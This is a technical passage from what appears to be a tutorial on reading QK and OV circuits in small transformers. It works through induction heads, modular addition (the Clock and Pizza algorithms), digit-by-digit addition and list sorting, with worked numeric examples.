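The query token is A, and only position 2 holds a copied A. If the head's OV table has 10 on the diagonal, the logits are about 9.74 for B, 0.13 for A and 0.07 for C, so the model outputs B.

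The bright diagonal is in the composed table W_E B_g M_h^T W_E^T. The head's plain QK table, W_E B_g W_E^T, is blank in this example, so someone who plotted only that table would conclude that the head averages over the whole list. If the plain table had a bright diagonal, the final A would attend to the first A and copy A instead of B.

Without the start token, the first A can attend only to itself, so the "previous-token" head copies A to A's own position. Positions 1 and 2 then both score 5 and get about 0.497 of the attention each. The logit is 5.00 for A and 4.97 for B, so the model repeats A. In Elhage and colleagues' model, the induction heads also attend to the start token when the current token has not appeared before, and they then write almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, which makes this attention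 barely visible.

Real previous-token heads are also less precise. The one in their model attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the present one and the one two back. If those weights were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the attention on B in the example would drop from 0.97 to about 0.89, so most of it would still be on B.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account in two ways. They ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which words follow each other are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also computed eigenvalues for the composed QK term and the OV table of every head. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both, as matching and copying require. This second test isn't circular, even though they had originally picked out these heads by their K-composition scores, because a high score doesn't make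 the eigenvalues positive or constrain the OV table.

An attention pattern alone would be weaker evidence. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, which studies a two-layer model with 8 heads per layer, defines induction heads by where they attend, and more than one mechanism fits that definition. If the residual stream contains position embeddings, as it does in many small algorithmic models, a first-layer head can find the earlier A and copy its position to the final A. The second-layer head can then use Q-composition to attend one position further on, to B, which is where the K-composition mechanism also attends. The two mechanisms differ in the composed tables, where the Q-composition mechanism has no matching diagonal in its K-composition term.

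The minimal circuit also has a problem when a token has had two different successors. In the sequence A B C … D B E … A B, the current token is B, and both C and E come after an earlier B, so the head splits its attention between them. Information about the token before B would resolve the ambiguity. After the correction to their diagram, Elhage and colleagues found that two of their induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* describes a similar arrangement of an induction head and a head that averages over the previous four or five tokens. Together they can continue repeated sequences of two to five tokens.

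*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, a self-published study, trained six two-layer models from different seeds on prompts that list names with a word for each and then ask for one name's word. All six reached validation accuracy of at least 99.97% and had a retrieval head in the second layer. Which of the layer's two heads did the retrieval varied between models, but this means little because heads within a layer have no natural order. A more substantial difference is that the head whose removal did the most damage was in the first layer in five models and in the second layer in the sixth. The step that matches the query to the right pair was the hardest to locate. Probes, which are used to read a variable from the model's internal vectors, did not find it reliably in any of the six. Because these models have MLP layers, the matching may not reduce to a diagonal in one composed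 table.

### The first character that has not repeated

McDougall's August 2023 model has two layers with three heads each, so it has the 16 paths counted above. Its vocabulary has ten letters, from a to j. At every position it must output the first character that has occurred only once so far. For a, b, a, c, b, the correct outputs are a, a, b, b, c. The model gets about 99% of outputs right.

McDougall found that the model adds up evidence for and against each letter, rather than counting each letter and then scanning from the left as a programmer would. In his notation, which numbers layers and heads from zero, head 0.2 is head 2 of the first layer and head 1.0 is head 0 of the second.

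Repetition of a letter is evidence against predicting it. Some first-layer heads attend from a letter to its earlier copies. In a list with three a's, head 0.2 attends from the second and third to the first, which marks the later two as duplicates. Head 1.0 then attends to the marked positions and lowers the logit of a. The first-layer output directs head 1.0's attention to the duplicates through K-composition. It also supplies, through V-composition, part of the signal that lowers the logit.

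An early letter that differs from the letters after it is more likely to be the right answer. At the second position this rule is exact, because the first letter is the right answer if and only if the second letter is different. At later positions it's only a correlation, since an early letter may differ from the current one and still have a duplicate in between. First-layer heads attend from each position to early letters that differ from the letter at that position, and V-composition with the second layer raises those letters' logits.

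These boosting paths are hard to see in the attention patterns. Suppose ten positions come after an early c, and each gives it a weight of 0.2 in the first layer. A second-layer head at the last position gives each of those ten positions a weight of 0.1, so its attention pattern looks flat and puts no weight on the c. Yet the virtual head's weight on c is 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the entry for c in the combined OV table is 20, the path adds 4 to c's logit, even though each route through the ten positions adds only 0.4. The suppressing paths are easier to see because they concentrate on a few duplicates.

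Splitting the logits by path shows which paths are boosting paths. For each pair of heads, the researcher multiplies the two recorded attention patterns and uses the result to weight the rows of the combined table W_E M_h M_g W_U. This gives the amount the path adds to each letter's logit for that list. When c was the first letter and the right answer, the paths that raised its logit most had the highest entries for c in the combined tables.

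In a model without layer normalisation, the contributions of the 16 paths sum exactly to the logits. McDougall's model uses layer normalisation, so each contribution must also be divided by the recorded σ of every normalisation on its path, and a path through both layers passes through more of them than a path through one. McDougall cautioned that the scales in one of his plots might be slightly off. The method also doesn't show which first-layer head is responsible for an effect of K-composition. When a duplicate marker draws more attention to an a, the extra suppression appears only as a larger contribution from the second-layer head. Identifying the first-layer head requires going back to the composed QK tables.

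The combined tables also show that the path through heads 0.2 and 1.0 lowers the logit of a but raises that of c. A single number for the whole table would hide this difference. For example, if the diagonal had −6 for a, 6 for c and 0 for the other letters, its average would be 0, the same as for a table of all zeros.

| Second-layer head | Letters it boosts or suppresses |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | a, c |
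| 1.1 | d, e, f, j |
| 1.2 | b, g, h, i |

Each letter belongs to exactly one head. McDougall guessed that a more even split of three, three and four letters might work better, so the division probably depends partly on the course of training as well as on the task. The four second-layer heads in the unique-token counter of *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* divide the symbols among themselves in a similar way.

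### Two hops in five layers

In a model with more than two layers, even a plain induction head can form in several places. A three-layer model with one head per layer can build it from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained several thousand such models while varying the initial strength of two connections. Which circuit formed depended on those two strengths. The circuit in layers 1 and 2, for example, formed only when a connection used by a different circuit started out strong.

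The training data also affect how quickly an induction head forms. If A is usually paired with B throughout training, the model can memorise the pair without using the list. In two-layer models, Musat and colleagues found that this memorised solution came first and slowed the formation of the induction head. Under their simplifying assumptions, the induction head's training signal shrinks to a fraction f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v, where f_r is the share of queries about rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and f_v is the share of the remaining queries whose answer differs from the usual one. If both are 0.1, only 19% of the signal is left. Researchers who want an induction head to study should therefore pair the tokens at random.

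The largest experiment used two-hop induction, in which the model has to follow two pairs in a row. Given the pairs "b c" and "a b" and the query "a", the answer is "c", because a leads to b and b leads to c. Two attention-only models, each with five layers and one head per layer, were trained on lists of nine blocks.

To describe what the models learned, their weights were expressed in terms of elementary actions, such as "attend to the previous position" or "match the current token with what the first head wrote". The possible actions follow from the path expansion. With one head per layer, there is 1 query-key combination in the first layer and 4 in the second, and the number keeps quadrupling to 256 in the fifth. Each combination can compare tokens in two ways and positions in two ways, which gives 1,364 attention actions across the five layers. Another 64 actions cover the output, for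 a total of 1,428.

The elimination procedure works as follows:

1. Keep only the part of the trained weights that the 1,428 actions can express.
2. Remove each remaining action in turn and measure the loss on a fixed batch of examples.
3. Permanently remove the action whose absence raises the loss least. To save time, accept any removal that raises the loss by 1% or less without trying the others.
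4. Repeat until even the cheapest removal would push the loss above a chosen limit.

Theory predicts four actions: one that attends to the previous token, two that look up a match, and one that reads out the result. Both models had all four. In the second model, the first three are in layers 1, 2 and 3, and the last is in the output. Given the list b c, a b, a, this model finds what follows b before it finds what follows a, which is slightly surprising. Layer 1 copies each token to the next position. In layer 2, the b in a b attends to c, because c follows the earlier b, and copies c to its own position. In layer 3, the final a attends to that b, because it follows the earlier a, and copies the c stored there. The output then reads out c.

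So the model does the second hop first, and the final position never has to retrieve b and then search for it. V-composition, which hardly mattered in Elhage and colleagues' language model, links the two lookups. The circuit works only if the pair b c comes before a b, as it did in the training lists, because otherwise the b in a b could not attend to the c.

The elimination left three helpers in the first model and one in the second, in addition to the four expected actions. The table shows the accuracy as more parts are removed.

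| Parts kept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| All trained weights | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 actions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| Actions left after elimination | 0.922 (7 actions) | 0.844 (5 actions) |
| The four expected actions | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The first two rows suggest that the list of actions omits nothing important. The rise from 0.938 to 0.953 probably comes from a single example, because every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/64 to within rounding, which suggests the batch had 64 lists.

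The last two rows are harder to dismiss, because without the helpers, accuracy falls by 33 percentage points in the first model and by 12.5 in the second. Musat and colleagues' appendix correctly describes the effect in the first model as much more than a slight refinement, although they write in their main text that the helpers "marginally increase the accuracy". Both models contain the textbook circuit, but it accounts for much less of their performance than its diagram would suggest.

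The second model's helper can be read directly from the layer 2 head's plain QK table, where a weak dark diagonal lowers the score of any key with the same token as the query. Every position can attend to itself, so this reduces the attention wasted on the query's own position. A search that keeps or removes whole heads could not have found the helper, because the layer 2 head is part of the circuit with or without it.

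## Arithmetic tasks and MLP layers

The circuit tables of models that do arithmetic often have regular stripes instead of diagonals and bands. The stripes are clearly not noise, but individual scores, such as −1.6 for one token and 0.6 for the next, don't explain the pattern. Most of these models also have an MLP layer, so the tables cover only part of the computation.

The standard example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed modulus p. On a clock face, for example, p = 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. The input is the two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, where the model gives its answer. The model has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalisation.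 It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

### Finding the frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. If a column of a table has an entry T_t for each token t, the amounts of the cosine and sine waves at frequency k are

c_k = (2/p) Σ_t T_t cos(2πkt/p),  s_k = (2/p) Σ_t T_t sin(2πkt/p)

For p = 5 and the column 2.00, 0.62, −1.62, −1.62, 0.62, the formula gives c_1 = 2 and zero for every other coefficient, so one number describes all five entries. With 113 tokens, there are 56 frequencies and a constant.

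Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to every column of the embedding matrix. Only six frequencies had much weight, and the rest of the model used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Keeping only these five in the logits lowered the loss by 70%, while removing any one of them raised it considerably. Models trained with four other seeds had three or four key frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between seeds. Two models can therefore use the same method but have differently spaced stripes in their heat maps, so comparing the maps cell by cell would be misleading.

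The tables also depend on when the analyst computes them. This model first memorised its training pairs, then built the periodic circuit between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, and only after that lost the memorised solution. During this last phase, test accuracy jumped, which is known as grokking, and the embedding became much sparser in frequency. Tables from an earlier checkpoint would mix the two solutions.

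The transform helps only if the tokens are in the right order. For modular multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites an earlier study in which networks seemed to use every frequency. But multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 5, the successive powers of 2, starting from 2^0, are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the logarithms of 3 and 4 are 3 and 2. Adding these modulo 4 gives 1, and 2^1 = 2, which equals 3 × 4 modulo 5. A table with a single frequency in logarithm order can therefore look spread over many frequencies in numerical order.

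### Adding by rotation

Each key frequency places the tokens around a circle. With w = 2πk/p, token a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Two trigonometric identities do this using only products:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The logit for each possible answer c is then

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc

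which is highest when c is the right answer.

For p = 5 and k = 1, each step is 72°. Tokens 3 and 4 are therefore at 216° and 288°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588) and (0.309, −0.951). To add them, the identities give a cosine of −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809 and a sine of −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588. These are the coordinates of token 2, at 144°.

| Answer c | cos wc | sin wc | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.809 |
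| 1 | 0.309 | 0.951 | 0.309 |
| 2 | −0.809 | 0.588 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.809 | −0.588 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.309 | −0.951 | −0.809 |

One frequency is enough for five tokens, but with 113 it leaves very small margins between the correct answer and some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer off by 16 still scores 0.994 and 0.962 at these frequencies, but it scores −0.65 at frequency 52. In the trained model, a weighted sum of the five waves explains 95% of the variation in the logits.

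### What the heads do and what the MLP does

The query token is always the equals sign, so only one row of each head's QK table matters. In all four heads this row is close to a single wave across the key tokens. The equals sign gets almost no attention itself, which leaves a and b to share it. The weight on a is roughly

0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb)

with a small sine term that I leave out here for simplicity. The weight on b is whatever remains.

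| Head | Frequency of its attention | Frequencies in its output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | Mostly 35 | Multiplies |
| 2 | 52 | Mostly 52 | Multiplies |
| 1 and 3 | 42, with opposite signs | All five | Together copy a and b |

Heads 1 and 3 have nearly identical OV circuits and opposite attention patterns. When one attends to a, the other attends to b, so their outputs add up to an unweighted sum of both numbers. Their selection between a and b cancels out, so either head's attention pattern is misleading on its own. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these heads compensate by amplifying them.

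Heads 0 and 2 do form products, because the attention weight and the value it multiplies both depend on the tokens. If such a head writes sin wa when it attends to a, the varying part of its attention adds

α(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb) = α[½ sin 2wa + ½ sin 2wb − sin w(a+b)]

The last term is the sine of the sum, which is required for addition. The matching calculation for the cosine gives α(cos wa − cos wb)², which contains cos w(a+b) but also an equal amount of cos w(a−b), which doesn't help with addition. So at frequencies 35 and 52, attention produces part of the answer along with unwanted terms that the MLP has to remove. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the heads produce little more than a sum of the two embeddings, and the MLP has to form the products.

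The ordinary OV table maps source tokens directly to logits, so it leaves out the MLP. For a model like this one, the table W_E W_V W_O W_in is more useful, where W_in is the MLP's input matrix. This table has a row for each source token and a column for each neuron. A second table, W_out W_U, maps neurons to output tokens. In the trained model, ten waves (a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies) reproduce this second table almost perfectly.

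The non-linear function, ReLU, sits between the two tables and replaces negative numbers with zero. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing the neurons with those formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The formulas describe what the neurons compute, but don't explain how ReLU produces it.

### The Clock and the Pizza

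*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) calls this method the Clock and describes another that needs no multiplication. It compares two fully accurate one-layer models with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Because its attention is constant, the second model's heads can only add the embeddings of a and b.

In the second method, the Pizza, the model averages the two points on the circle:

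average = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The average points along half the sum of the angles, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. The MLP then has to double the angle, which also removes the ambiguity because opposite directions have the same doubled angle.

A hypothetical MLP with five neurons can do this for p = 5. The neurons have preferred directions of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Each takes the dot product of the average with its preferred direction, applies ReLU, and writes the result in the direction at twice its preferred angle. For 3 + 4, the average is at 252° with a length of 0.809, which activates only the neurons at 216° and 288°, both equally. They write equal vectors at 72° and 216°, which sum to a vector at 144°, the direction of token 2.

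| Pair | Direction of average | Length | Active neurons | Direction of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 72° | 1 | 0°, 72°, 144° | 144° |
| 3, 4 | 252° | 0.809 | 216°, 288° | 144° |
| 0, 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0°, 72°, 144° | 144° |

All three pairs give the right answer, but the model is less confident when the average is short. With an even modulus the method can fail completely. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre of the circle, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers are still hard. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of the constant-attention model's embedding, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three and 100% for six. The ordinary model needed only three to reach 100%.

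Two measures distinguish the methods. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The responses are alike if the model adds the two embeddings. The constant-attention model scored 99.37%, against 33.36% for the ordinary one. Distance irrelevance is low if the logit of the right answer depends mainly on a − b, as in the Pizza method. The constant-attention model scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

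Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. Increasing the share of learned attention moved the models from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider models needed a larger share to switch. But only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the tokens along lines or more complicated curves, so the Clock and the Pizza don't explain most of the networks.

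### One method or two?

Later work casts doubt on whether the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. *Modular addition without black-boxes* studied a model with constant attention, so its heads could not multiply. The Clock formula still fitted its logits better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 versus 0.86), because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave contributes most to the correct answer when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza is weak. Clock-like logits are therefore poor evidence that the attention heads perform multiplication.

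The Clock and Pizza formulas also overlap, so a good fit to one means little without a comparison with the other. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), waves suited to the Clock explained 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza logits, and vice versa. The networks in that study had distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, even higher than Zhong and colleagues' Clock.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the neurons instead of the logits. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock model and took a group of neurons that share a frequency. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the group's inputs. These inputs formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza model, whereas in a true Clock they would lie on the edge of a circle. The neurons were also most active when a and b were close, supposedly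 a mark of the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly finds that neurons in both models narrow down the answer in the same way, though the details differ.

The case for one shared method now looks stronger, at least for networks with circular embeddings. The attention circuits still matter, since heads 0 and 2 in Nanda and colleagues' model do multiply. But token-dependent attention is not enough to establish a Clock. An analyst also has to add up the heads' outputs and check whether the products remain in the sum.

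### How far the MLP is understood

*Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how ReLU neurons double an angle. The five neurons above are a crude version of an integral over all preferred directions φ:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 − φ)] cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c)

A trained network approximates the integral with a finite number of neurons, each contributing one rectangle under the curve. The weights fit this description well. In the main model, each neuron's output angle is almost exactly twice its input angle, and the approximation is off by 3% to 5%.

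Proving this without running every input is harder. The best quick bounds allow errors of 48% to 70%, because they cannot account for how gaps between some neurons offset crowding between others. The explanation also does not hold for every model. In 100 of 151 seeds, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. The error was below 10% in 82% of the 358 frequency groups in those models.

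Other tasks show how easily an explanation of an MLP can be incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for the same kind of network. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed, and could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from either explanation. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models, and verifying it took a third of the time needed to check every input. These networks have no attention, so QK and OV tables would not have helped.

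Such successes depend on a task with known mathematical structure. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported little success in reverse-engineering MLP layers in small networks trained on real data. Even for recognising handwritten digits, only a network without a hidden layer was easy to explain. Gross and colleagues also left MLP layers to future work. There has since been some progress in large models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 MLP neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

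### Adding digit by digit

McDougall's September 2023 model adds two numbers digit by digit, using two attention layers and no MLP. Each output digit depends on the sum of two digits modulo 10 and on whether the pair to their right produces a carry.

Some first-layer heads detect carries by ranking the digits. Their QK tables rank them, from highest score to lowest, as 0, 9, 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5, and the head attends to whichever of the two digits ranks higher. There is a carry exactly when that digit is 5 or more. A 0 never produces a carry, and a 9 always does unless the other digit is 0, which ranks above it. If neither digit is 0 or 9, a 1 can be paired with at most an 8, so it never produces a carry either, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining digits in order. The rule is correct for all 100 digit pairs.

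When the columns of this QK table are in numerical order, they are bright at both edges and dim in the middle, which looks nothing like a test for sums of 10. The ranking also predicts where the model should perform worse. Neighbours in the ranking add up to 9 or 10, the sums on either side of the boundary. The head gives the right digit 88% of its attention if their scores differ by 2, but only 62% if they differ by 0.5.

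Other heads collect the digits for the sum. Some attend equally to both digits. Others follow the reverse ranking and, together with a head that follows the ranking, copy both digits. Heads 1 and 3 of the modular-addition model cancel each other's preferences in much the same way.

By the end of the first layer, the model represents the sum modulo 10 as a point on a circle and the carry as a separate direction. By the end of the second, only an angle remains, with the ten possible digits spaced 36° apart. McDougall suspected that trigonometric identities produce the circle but did not confirm this. His short account also leaves out carries that pass through several digits, as in 199 + 1. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez in which transformers divided the task similarly, handling each digit in a separate stream.

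### The sign of a running total

McDougall's November 2023 model, which classifies a running total as positive, negative or zero, has much simpler tables. Its one head attends equally to every token so far, and the head's OV circuit writes each token's value along a single direction. A 3 moves the residual stream three times as far as a 1, and a −1 moves it the opposite way.

Equal attention averages values instead of summing them, so the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 give the same result even though their totals are 4 and 8. The mean has the same sign as the total, so the sign can still be recovered in principle. In practice, this is harder for long lists because the same total gives a smaller mean. A total of 1 gives a mean of 0.5 after two tokens but 0.05 after twenty, which is difficult to tell from zero.

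The MLP sharpens this distinction. Four neurons raise the "positive" logit and lower the "negative" one when the mean is above zero, and two do the reverse when it is below. Without the MLP, the model tends to output "zero" whenever the mean is small. If the "positive" logit is g times the mean and the "zero" logit is a constant h, then g must be more than 20 times h for the model to classify a total of 1 correctly after twenty tokens. Large weights can achieve this, which is probably how Wilhelm's version without an MLP reached 100% accuracy, but weight decay penalizes them.

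### A network with no rule to find

The network in Stephen Casper's transformer challenge takes inputs like those used for modular addition, two numbers from 0 to 112 and a fixed third token, but it outputs only 0 or 1. Plotted for all 12,769 pairs, the correct labels form black and white regions, and the network matches 98.6% of them.

The solvers found no pattern in the QK circuits, so they fixed every head's attention at its average, and the network still got 92.7% of the labels right. With attention fixed, the vector entering the MLP is a constant plus one vector for each number, and nearly all the information about the label lies in two directions. Along each direction, each number adds an amount that can be looked up in a list, with separate lists for the first and second numbers. The network outputs 1 if the totals along both directions pass their thresholds, and the MLP does little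 more than combine these two tests.

This description reproduces 97.9% of the frozen network's answers. It consists of two thresholds and four lists, each with one entry per token. The solvers found no formula for the lists and concluded that the network had memorised the shapes of the regions in compressed form. The description is much shorter than a list of 12,769 labels, but it gives no rule that would extend to new numbers.

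Attention still matters somewhat. Freezing it changes about 7% of the answers, or roughly 900 pairs, and the solvers regard its variation as essentially noise that the network learned to correct for. They also tested the two-direction account on the full network by replacing internal values with values from other inputs wherever the account implied that this should make no difference. About 94% of the labels stayed correct.

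Casper accepted the solution but saw the missing rule as a limitation. He argued that if networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning a program, researchers should not expect to find algorithms like the one for modular addition. His network is only one example, but researchers could not have told from its high accuracy that it lacked such an algorithm.

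## Solutions divided between heads

An OV table can look like noise even in a model with perfect accuracy, because the logits depend on the sum of all the heads' outputs. Uninterpretable entries in one head's table may cancel against entries in another's. In the modular-addition model, for example, heads 1 and 3 are each biased toward one of the two numbers, but these biases cancel in the sum.

### When OV tables add up

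Two heads that attend alike can share one OV circuit in any proportion, because only the sum of their tables affects the model's answers. Each table can also contain entries that the other cancels. If the model needs a copying table C, one head can hold ½C + N and the other ½C − N, where N is any table at all. In this made-up example with three tokens, C has 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere:

| Source token | N | Head 1: ½C + N | Head 2: ½C − N | Sum |
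|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 7, −7 | 5, 7, −7 | 5, −7, 7 | 10, 0, 0 |
| 1 | −6, 0, 6 | −6, 5, 6 | 6, 5, −6 | 0, 10, 0 |
| 2 | 8, −8, 0 | 8, −8, 5 | −8, 8, 5 | 0, 0, 10 |

Neither head has its largest entry on the diagonal in any row. After centring, each head's copying score is only 0.38, while the score for their sum is 1. Analysed alone, head 1 would appear to add one modulo 3, because attending to 0 favours 1, attending to 1 favours 2, and attending to 2 favours 0. Head 2 would appear to subtract one, although the model as a whole neither adds nor subtracts one.

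Weight decay makes a large N unlikely, because N increases the weights without improving any answer. But weight decay can't always remove N. If each head had only two dimensions, its table would have rank at most 2, while a table with 5s on the diagonal for three tokens has rank 3. The two tables could still add up to C, but only with a non-zero N.

If N has 5, 5, −5 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, the heads' diagonals are 10, 10, 0 and 0, 0, 10. The first head copies the first two tokens and the second copies the third, a pattern called vocabulary splitting. If N has 7 all along its diagonal, one head has 12 all along its diagonal and the other has −2. The first head then copies every token, while the second weakly suppresses every token, an effect called copy suppression. Trained sorting models show both vocabulary splitting and copy suppression.

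Adding the tables is not valid if the heads attend differently. With attention patterns A¹ and A², the two heads of a one-layer model together add this to the logits at position i:

Σ_j (A¹_ij + A²_ij) t_j ½C + Σ_j (A¹_ij − A²_ij) t_j N

The second term reintroduces N. Take the list 0, 1, and suppose head 1 gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8 to the two tokens while head 2 gives all its attention to the 0. According to the summed table, the logits for 0, 1 and 2 should be 6, 4 and 0, so the model should output 0. But head 1 adds −3.8, 5.4 and 3.4, and head 2 adds 5, −7 and 7. The logits are therefore 1.2, −1.6 and 10.4, and the model outputs 2, which isn't in the list.

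It is therefore worth comparing the heads' centred QK tables, including the position tables, before adding their OV tables.

### Sorting with one head

A single head is enough to sort a list of different numbers. Qi and Zhong's models do this with the same QK pattern as Huang and colleagues' sorting model. The bright entries are all above the diagonal, so each number attends to larger ones, and the head copies what it attends to. In the sequence 7, 5, 12, 3, separator, 3, the last 3 attends mainly to the 5, so the head copies the 5.

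This filter gets weaker with distance. Because the lists contained ten different numbers from 0 to 14, the next number was never more than 6 above the current one. When it was exactly 6 above, the query token's own score was higher than the correct key's. Only nine sets of numbers have such a gap, and the model's highest loss was on one of them, 0 followed by 6 to 14. The model still sorted all nine, most likely because they all appeared in training.

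Qi and Zhong found a different method in a model that can attend forwards as well as backwards and that handles repeated numbers. It computes the number at each place in the sorted list directly, without using the one before. For place k, counting from 0, the logit of each candidate x follows

f_k(x) = (k + ½)x + Σ_i min(0, a_i − x)

where the a_i are the numbers in the list. The first term rises steadily with x, and every number in the list lowers the slope by 1 once x has passed it. For the list 3, 3, 10 and k = 1, the slope is 1.5 up to 3 and −0.5 just after it, so the highest logit is at 3. For k = 2, the slopes are 2.5 up to 3, 0.5 from 3 to 10, and −0.5 after that, so the answer is 10.

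The tables for this method differ greatly from those of the filter. The QK table is nearly flat across most numbers, which gives their contributions equal weight. Each OV row peaks at the token's own value and falls on both sides. The rising term comes from attention to the start token, and this attention increases with k.

Qi and Zhong's weaker model, which sorted only 98.6% of random lists with repeats, seems to divide the two methods by vocabulary within a single head. Its QK table is nearly flat for numbers 0 to 4 but has the filter's triangular pattern for 5 to 9. To test this, they gave every position the same query vector, so the current number could no longer affect attention. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003, and accuracy reached 100%. They suggest that the filter is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat.

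### Sorting with two heads

McDougall's October 2023 model uses the same filter to sort ten different numbers from 0 to 50, but it has two heads. One head handles numbers from roughly 28 to 37, and the other handles most of the rest.

The attention pattern looks wrong when three numbers are close together. If the list contains 20, 21 and 22, the current 20 may attend more to 22 than to 21, yet the model still outputs 21. This is due to the off-diagonal entries of the OV table, through which attending to a number also raises the logits of the numbers just below it and lowers the logits of those just above it.

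Suppose attending to a number adds 10 to its own logit, 4 to the logit of the number below and −2 to the logit of the number above. If the attention weights are 0.45 on 21 and 0.55 on 22, the logit of 21 is 4.5 + 2.2 = 6.7, and the logit of 22 is 5.5 − 0.9 = 4.6. With only the diagonal entries, 22 would have the higher logit, at 5.5 against 4.5 for 21. A researcher who dismissed the off-diagonal entries as noise would therefore predict mistakes that the model doesn't make.

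Large jumps between neighbouring numbers do cause mistakes, which fits the high losses that Urdshals and Urdshals measured for pairs of distant numbers.

### How the heads come to divide the vocabulary

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals) follows this kind of model through training. During roughly the first hundred steps, the loss falls steeply and diagonals begin to form in the OV tables. The diagonals then become clear but overlap, so both heads copy many of the same numbers. Later the overlap disappears, each head copies its own blocks of neighbouring numbers, and the QK tables divide into matching blocks.

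The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures a solution's complexity by estimating how narrow the low-loss region around the trained weights is. A lower LLC means that more nearby weight settings work almost as well, which can be taken as a sign of a simpler solution. The LLC dropped as the heads divided the vocabulary between them, even without weight decay. The rank of the tables was a less reliable guide to complexity. In a run without layer normalisation, the rank fell sharply while the model was still only about 20% accurate.

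The number of blocks depends on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. To choose between two close numbers, a head needs scores that fall steeply from one token to the next. A steep fall can't continue over a long stretch of the vocabulary without very large scores, so smaller gaps lead to more, shorter blocks. Relative to the average size of the QK entries, the fitted trend gives a fall of about 0.10 per token when the mean gap is 4.7, and about 0.19 when it is 2.5. The product of the fall and the gap hardly changes. This supports the explanation, but Urdshals and Urdshals didn't change the steepness directly to see whether the model then did best on lists with different gaps.

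In a model trained on lists of closely spaced numbers, the vocabulary at first split between the two heads, but one head's blocks kept shrinking. That head developed a dark diagonal across the whole vocabulary, while the other copied every number. The two heads' QK tables became similar. This is copy suppression, which other researchers had already found in the language model GPT-2.

Urdshals and Urdshals think it arises because these lists vary too little for a second head to help much. Weight decay shrinks that head until it is too weak to handle even a small block alone, but it can still make small corrections everywhere. On even more uniform lists, weight decay shrinks the second head to almost nothing and the other head does all the sorting.

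| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance of the gaps | Usual result with two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, no restriction | 4.7 | 14.7 | Vocabulary splitting |
| Ten numbers, widely spaced lists removed | 2.7–3.3 | 3.9–6.3 | Vocabulary splitting |
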